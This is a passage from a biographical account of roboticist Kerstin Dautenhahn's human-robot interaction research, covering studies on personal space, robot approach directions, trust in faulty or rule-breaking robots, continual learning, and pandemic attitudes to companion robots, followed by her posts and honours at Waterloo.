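The group began its research on robots in homes in a university conference room furnished as a living room. It used a PeopleBot, a commercial robot that is roughly human-sized and looks plainly mechanical. In 2004 the group invited 28 adults, all from the university, to spend time with the robot there.

In *Close Encounters*, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues compared the distances people keep from a robot with those they keep from each other. Northern Europeans generally talk to friends from 45 centimetres to 1.2 metres away and to strangers from farther away, and they let only intimates come closer than 45 centimetres. The researchers asked each volunteer to walk up to the robot and stop at a comfortable distance. Then the robot drove towards the volunteer, who said "stop" when it was near enough.

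About 40% walked to within half a metre of the robot, and about 40% let it come that close to them, which most people would not let a stranger do. Yet 82% of the volunteers said they had not felt uncomfortable in front of the robot. Affection probably doesn't explain the closeness, since fewer than 20% wanted a robot as a friend or companion. Walters and colleagues suggested that these people saw the robot as another household machine rather than a social being, and Dautenhahn made the same point in cs4fn: "You are happy to move close to your microwave".

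The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it against others. The volunteers had already spent five to ten minutes in the room with the robot, which may have reassured them. A safety system also stopped the robot at half a metre, about the edge of the intimate zone, so the study could not show how much closer these people would have let it come. Most of the others kept a distance suited to talking with friends, and about 10% kept the robot more than 1.2 metres away. Those distances may only have been convenient for looking at it.

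The group also wanted to know how people felt from moment to moment, which a questionnaire at the end cannot capture. *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions*, by Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn, described a small box with a slider that ran from a happy face to a sad one. cs4fn called it a "comfort button". The box transmitted the slider's position about ten times a second, and the researchers matched the readings to video.

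The volunteers carried the slider device while they walked between a pile of books and a whiteboard, copying out titles, with the robot moving around them. Radio interference from the cameras corrupted the signal, and most people forgot about the slider after the first task. Koay and colleagues analysed only the seven clearest records. Most of these seven people disliked the robot blocking their way, moving behind them and heading straight for them. Two moved the slider when the robot was behind them but showed no visible discomfort, so an observer with only the video would have missed their reaction. Seven records are enough to show that the device could work, but too few to show how common these dislikes are.

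### Approaching a seated person

In *How May I Serve You?* (2006), Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues tested which direction a robot should approach from when bringing a television remote control to someone sitting in an armchair. They expected people to prefer the front, where they could see the robot all the time. The first of two trials, with about 38 volunteers, took place in front of spectators at a convention in April 2005. The second took place in a quieter laboratory setting, where 15 people each experienced every approach twice. An operator drove the robot to its starting point, and it then approached by itself from the front, left or right. The researchers varied the order of the approaches, and in the second trial they also moved the television from one side to the other in case it was drawing people's attention.

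| Direction of approach | Preferred it (both trials) | Average comfort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 4.15 |
| Left | 28% | 3.76 |
| Front | 13% | 2.43 |

Contrary to the expectation, 80% of the participants liked the frontal approach least, including 90% of the men and 67% of the women. In the laboratory trial, eight of the 15 said the robot stopped too close when it came from the front, and none said so when it came from the side. The researchers found no link between handedness and preference, but with only three left-handed participants, they were unlikely to detect one.

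Some participants in early trials said they felt watched and judged and that the converted rooms did not feel like a home. The group therefore rented a two-bedroom ground-floor flat near the university, furnished its living room and called it the Robot House. In the main trial there, the robot brought snacks to 42 students and staff. Half of them stood or sat in the open, and the other half sat at a table or stood against a wall.

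Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2007) reported in *Robotic etiquette* that seated people in the flat still disliked the robot approaching from the front, even with a table in between. People standing in the open minded it less. Participants did not usually like the robot to come from directly behind, and preferred it to take a longer route and stay in view. Their preference for an approach from the right was weak enough for a designer to ignore if the left was more convenient. None of them had dealt with robots before, and Walters and colleagues said that only longer studies could show whether the preferences would last.

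In *Socially intelligent robots* (2007), Dautenhahn used the word "robotiquette" for social rules that would make a robot's behaviour comfortable and acceptable to people. The group required a companion robot to do useful tasks and to do them in a way that suited the people around it. These requirements could conflict, since the shortest path to an armchair may be the one its occupant likes least. Engineers at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, used the group's results in a motion planner that accounted for a person's posture and field of view as well as the risk of collision. The work was related to Dautenhahn's doctorate, in which she had studied how people choose their own paths.

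### Fear of robots and too much trust in them

In these years Dautenhahn worried that most people saw robots as potentially evil, according to the magazine cs4fn. The magazine blamed Western films, in which a mechanical villain makes a good story, and said that in Japan, by contrast, robots were popular. Dautenhahn hoped that friendly robots would change people's minds. She said that robots as assistants "can potentially be very useful in many application areas".

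She also took part in writing rules for the people who make them. In 2010 two British research councils, for engineering and for the humanities, brought together a group of experts who drew up five Principles of Robotics, and Dautenhahn was one of the authors. In brief, the principles are:

- Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
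- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including rights to privacy.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users. Its machine nature should be transparent.
- It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

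The fourth principle is awkward for social robotics, which often works by giving a machine the outward signs of a feeling. KASPAR's bare cables fit the principle well, but its sincere-looking smile fits less well.

A later experiment suggested that people might trust robots too readily. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, including Dautenhahn, compared people's reactions to a competent robot and a faulty one in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015). *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), by the same four researchers, gives more detail about the set-up and the participants' reasons.

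Forty people aged 19 to 60 each came to the university's Robot House, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. For some it worked properly, while for others it carried out a choice incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then made odd requests, asking the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave out the password to the friend's account.

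Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as those who had the working robot. Across both conditions, 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. Their willingness depended more on the kind of request than on the robot's competence, and Salem and colleagues suggested that whether people could undo the result mattered.

When asked to explain their actions, 26 participants gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning that they had just followed instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight referred to the experiment or said that they would not normally behave like this, and more may have felt that way, because nobody asked them directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. A few mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience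 to authority.

This makes it hard to say how much the experiment reveals about trust. A reviewer objected that trust requires something to be at stake, and a participant in an approved university study can assume that nothing very bad will happen. An ethics board would be unlikely to allow a test with real danger. Salem and colleagues accepted these limits but thought the possibility of blind obedience needed attention before robots entered people's homes. They gave the example of a person with dementia who takes another dose of medicine each time a malfunctioning robot repeats the same reminder.

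## What has she done at the University of Waterloo, and which honours has she received?

Dautenhahn was not looking for a new post when the University of Waterloo approached her about a research chair. She first visited Canada for the job interview, in January 2018, and started work that August. In *From therapy robots to a one-of-a-kind research lab*, an October 2024 interview from Canada 150 Research Chairs, she called moving "a complicated but also a fast decision".

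According to the interview, the offer stood out because she would join a highly regarded faculty in a tech-friendly city, at a time when the Brexit vote had unsettled research funding in Britain. University Affairs' *The C150 Research Chairs program is ending* reported that the vote also influenced several other researchers who came to Canada under the same scheme.

### Two research chairs

The Canadian government announced the Canada 150 Research Chairs in its 2017 budget to mark the country's 150th anniversary. The scheme aimed to attract leading researchers from abroad, including Canadians who had left. The scheme's *About the program* gives its total funding as $117.6 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars). Each chair lasted seven years, paid either $350,000 or $1 million a year, and was not renewable. The government planned for 25 chairs and filled 24, two of them at Waterloo.

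Dautenhahn's chair in intelligent robotics was one of the smaller ones, worth $2.45 million over the seven years. The University of Waterloo said in *Top robotics researcher coming to Waterloo from UK* (2018) that it would invest almost $10 million of its own to support her research, for new faculty members, graduate students and infrastructure. Chrystopher Nehaniv, her husband and long-time collaborator at Hertfordshire, moved with her and became a professor of engineering at Waterloo.

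When the chair ended in 2025, she moved to a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in Socially Intelligent Robotics, worth $1.4 million. Tier 1 chairs are for established researchers and are part of a continuing federal programme. According to AcademicJobs, they pay $200,000 a year for seven years and can be renewed once, so she receives less federal money each year than before but could hold this chair for longer.

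According to the University of Waterloo's *Four Waterloo researchers awarded almost $4 million*, the new chair supports her team's work, which aims to build robots that communicate through voice, gesture and expression, learn from experience and adapt to the person they are with. The team will focus on helping older adults, supporting therapy for children with disabilities, and using robot coaches to improve access to mental health services for adolescents and university students.

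### The laboratory and its people

Dautenhahn used the first chair to set up SIRRL, her laboratory at Waterloo. Her main appointment is in electrical and computer engineering, with cross-appointments in computer science and in mechanical and mechatronics engineering. Earlier biographies also list systems design engineering, but her current profile does not. She remains a visiting professor at Hertfordshire and has continued to publish with colleagues there.

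Moojan Ghafurian, a research professor in Dautenhahn's department, has been one of her closest collaborators in Canada. According to dblp, a computer science bibliography, Ghafurian is first author of their reviews of social robots in dementia care (2021) and in health and wellbeing (2025). She also led the laboratory's research on attitudes to robots during the pandemic. Nehaniv has worked mainly on how robots learn, often with Ali Ayub, who was at Waterloo and then at Concordia University in Montreal. Among the other regular co-authors, Shruti Chandra has worked on robots in stuttering therapy, Samira Rasouli on social anxiety, and Elaheh Sanoubari on bullying among children.

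### Teaching a robot that forgets

A household robot has to keep learning, because nobody can program it in advance for every object in every home. Neural networks that recognise images are poorly suited to this. Training adjusts the connections inside a network, so a network trained only on new objects loses most of what it had learned about the old ones. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting.

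Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how people respond when a robot forgets what they have taught it. A journal version followed in 2025. Sixty students each made five visits to a laboratory, over 25 days on average, to teach a Fetch, a wheeled robot with a camera and one long arm. At each visit the student put five household objects on a table, typed a name for each on a tablet, and saved as many pictures as they liked. They then asked the robot to find objects from that day or earlier, and it pointed to the one it had chosen. If it was wrong, they could teach it again. (The students got a written list to remind them of the names they had given the objects.)

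The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each of three learning methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the network only on the latest pictures. The researchers expected it to forget.
- Centroid-based concept learning (CBCL) leaves the network alone. A network trained beforehand turns each picture into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. The method groups the positions for each object and stores the centre of every group. New objects add centres but do not move the old ones. To name an object, the robot takes a weighted vote among the nearest centres.
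- Joint training keeps all the pictures and retrains the network on the whole collection each time. In theory this gives the best result, but the training takes longer after every visit.

| Method | Objects found, visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visits 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | about 50% | about 30% | about 25% |
| CBCL | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Joint training | about 60% | about 60% | about 45% |

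Students who taught the forgetful robot trusted it less as the visits went on, and found it less competent and less usable. The researchers had also expected teaching to feel like more work over time, but the students' workload ratings stayed the same. The students didn't find any of the three versions very trustworthy or competent, which is not surprising, since even the best results in the table mean the robot failed about four times in ten.

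The percentages reflect what the students chose to test as well as what the robot remembered. In the later visits, many of those with the forgetful robot tested it more on new objects than on old ones, which raised its score. Some also called a green cup, a red cup and a black mug "cup", so the robot kept getting new examples of a word it would otherwise have forgotten. Joint training did worse than CBCL from the third visit on, although it was supposed to be the upper limit. Ayub and colleagues warned that methods that do well on pictures collected by researchers may be unreliable when ordinary people do the teaching.

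The volunteers were all students aged 18 to 37, and about a third knew something about programming robots. Older people, whom Dautenhahn's companion robots are partly meant to help, might be either more or less patient than the students with a forgetful robot.

### A robot that cheats

In another study the researchers made the same kind of robot misbehave. Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour*, had 62 volunteers compete against a Fetch in a scavenger hunt, with the person and the robot taking turns. For a randomly chosen control group, the robot behaved properly. For the others, it broke four social rules, which Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, described in the master's thesis behind the article:

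- It stole the participant's object instead of collecting its own.
- It damaged boxes labelled "fragile" to get at an object.
- It made a disruptive noise in a laboratory that, as the participants knew, other people were using.
- It used part of the participant's turn to finish its own.

Lawrence chose these after reviewing earlier research with Melanie Jouaiti. Most of that research was about robots that moved or communicated in the wrong way, and much less was about general bad manners. He and Jouaiti designed the experiment, and he ran it with Negin Azizi and Kevin Fan. Dautenhahn, Nehaniv and the computer scientist Jesse Hoey supervised his thesis.

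Besides using questionnaires, the team filmed the participants and put sensors on their non-dominant hands to measure sweating and heartbeat, both of which change under stress. Participants who met the badly behaved robot trusted it less, enjoyed the game less, felt more discomfort and thought the robot less competent. They also talked more and showed more emotion, and their sensor readings indicated more stress.

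The different measures agree, which makes the result more convincing than questionnaires alone would. But the comparison covers all four violations together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Two of them, the theft and the stolen time, also put the participant at a disadvantage in the game, so people may have been reacting more to unfair play than to rudeness. A robot that is merely noisy in someone's kitchen might bother them less.

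A competitive game does not test whether people obey a robot, so people might distrust a rude robot and still follow its instructions, as they did with the faulty robot at Hertfordshire.

### Companion robots during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were unusually lonely, the laboratory asked about companion robots. Ghafurian, Ellard and Dautenhahn (2020) ran an online study with 102 people in May and June 2020 and repeated it with 132 people in January 2021. Colin Ellard is a psychologist at Waterloo.

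People whose lives the pandemic had changed were more positive about robots as companions, as were those with an older relative who lived alone or in a care home. Loneliness was linked to willingness to buy a robot. The second study gave the same results as the first, which makes a chance finding less likely.

Both studies took place during the pandemic, however, so neither could compare attitudes with pre-pandemic measurements. They also recorded what people said they might buy, which is often a poor guide to what they do buy. Ghafurian suggested in 2020 that the change in attitudes might last, but January 2021 was too early to find out because people were still isolating.

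### Robots for therapy and coaching

Much of the laboratory's other work extends what Dautenhahn began with autistic children to a wider group. Her team is working with two Ontario therapy providers, the KidsAbility Centre for Child Development and Kick Start Therapy, to develop robots for children with speech and language difficulties, such as stuttering. She is also working with specialists in optometry, engineering and psychology on a robot to help treat amblyopia, or "lazy eye". The team is also designing robots to coach university students in public speaking or support their mental health. In the 2024 interview, she said she hoped to take both student projects out of the laboratory within a year or two.

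The University of Waterloo's *New horizons for Waterloo's Canada 150 Chairs*, from June 2025, says the robots have demonstrated benefits for children with speech and language difficulties and help children learn about bullying and empathy. That makes the research sound more advanced than much of the published work. Most of the papers on stuttering and bullying that dblp lists up to 2024 are reviews, interviews, feasibility studies or design sessions with therapists, teachers and children. Such work can show what a clinic or school needs from a robot, but it would take a trial to show that a robot reduces a child's stuttering.

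### Honours

Dautenhahn has received most of her honours since she moved to Canada:

- **2018, lifelong Fellow of AISB.** The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour is a British body founded in 1964. It elects its fellows, as the philosopher Luciano Floridi noted when he became one, in *Two new elected fellows of the AISB* (2009). AISB's *Fellows* includes her in a short list of about a dozen living fellows but does not give reasons for their election.
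- **2019, IEEE Fellow,** for contributions to social robotics and human-robot interaction. The IEEE is the world's largest technical professional organisation. A candidate must already be a senior member and needs a nomination, and the board of directors makes the award, according to IEEE RAS's *Congratulations to the IEEE Fellows Class of 2023*.
- **2022, one of 35 honourees for Women in Robotics Engineering and Science** at IROS, a large international robotics conference.
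- **2023, Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada,** the country's national academy. Its existing members elect new fellows for outstanding scholarly, scientific or artistic achievement. She was one of 101 that year, according to University of Waterloo's *Electrical and computer engineering professor, Kerstin Dautenhahn, elected Fellow* (2023). Her own department gave her its research excellence award in the same year.

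Some accounts of her career also mention an earlier fellowship of the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity. People can apply or be nominated to become fellows, and they pay a subscription, so the title is weaker evidence of research achievement than her other honours. Her current University of Waterloo profile does not list it.

The same profile omits the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, where she has served on the executive board. A group of 22 scientists, engineers and legal scholars launched the foundation in London in December 2015 to press governments and companies to use robots ethically, IBTimes UK reported. A biography published by the *On Wisdom* podcast with her November 2023 interview lists the board role but not her election to the Royal Society of Canada two months earlier, so it may already have been out of date. She also belongs to the steering committee of TRANSOR,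 a research network on social robotics. A later biography, in TRANSOR's *The Steering Committee*, includes the Canadian fellowship but not the foundation. Her board membership has probably ended, although neither biography gives a departure date.

### What she has said about robots since 2018

Dautenhahn has not given a simple answer on whether robots should look human. In the abstract of a seminar she gave at the University of Waterloo while holding the Canada 150 chair, she wrote that humanoid, animal-like and machine-like robots each create "different expectations of their skills and abilities". A robot with a human face may therefore disappoint people if it cannot hold a conversation.

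She discussed social robots on the BBC's *Tech Tent* in the summer of 2021, after the Japanese company SoftBank had paused production of its humanoid robot Pepper. According to the University of Waterloo's *Prof. Dautenhahn on BBC Tech Tent* (2021), she recalled several social robots that had come and gone and contrasted them with Paro, a robotic seal that looks simple but is complex inside and has stayed in use. Paro is only one case, and its price or marketing may explain its survival just as well as its appearance does. Still, her preference for a simple exterior is consistent with the plain face her group gave KASPAR.

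The pandemic research found that people valued some human qualities in a robot, even one that does not look like a person. They rated the ability to show emotion and to recognise its user at least as highly as technical accuracy, according to the University of Waterloo's *Pandemic isolation increases acceptance of robot companions*. In that article Ghafurian, speaking for the team, said, "We never see social robots as human replacements", but she saw a place for them where people were deprived of human contact, as they were in 2020.

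Dautenhahn has been more enthusiastic about robots for children. In the October 2024 interview, she called children and robots "a match made in heaven" and said that nearly all children love robots. The withdrawal rate in the KASPAR trial was higher with the robot, which gives some reason for caution.

In June 2025 she made the same point about replacement as Ghafurian, saying that robots could be useful in many settings, "not replacing people, but taking advantage of the specific characteristics of robots". She had in mind, for example, that a robot does not judge the person practising with it, which could help a student who is nervous about speaking in public. When the university announced her new chair that October, it described her robots as tools for therapists and caregivers rather than substitutes for them.
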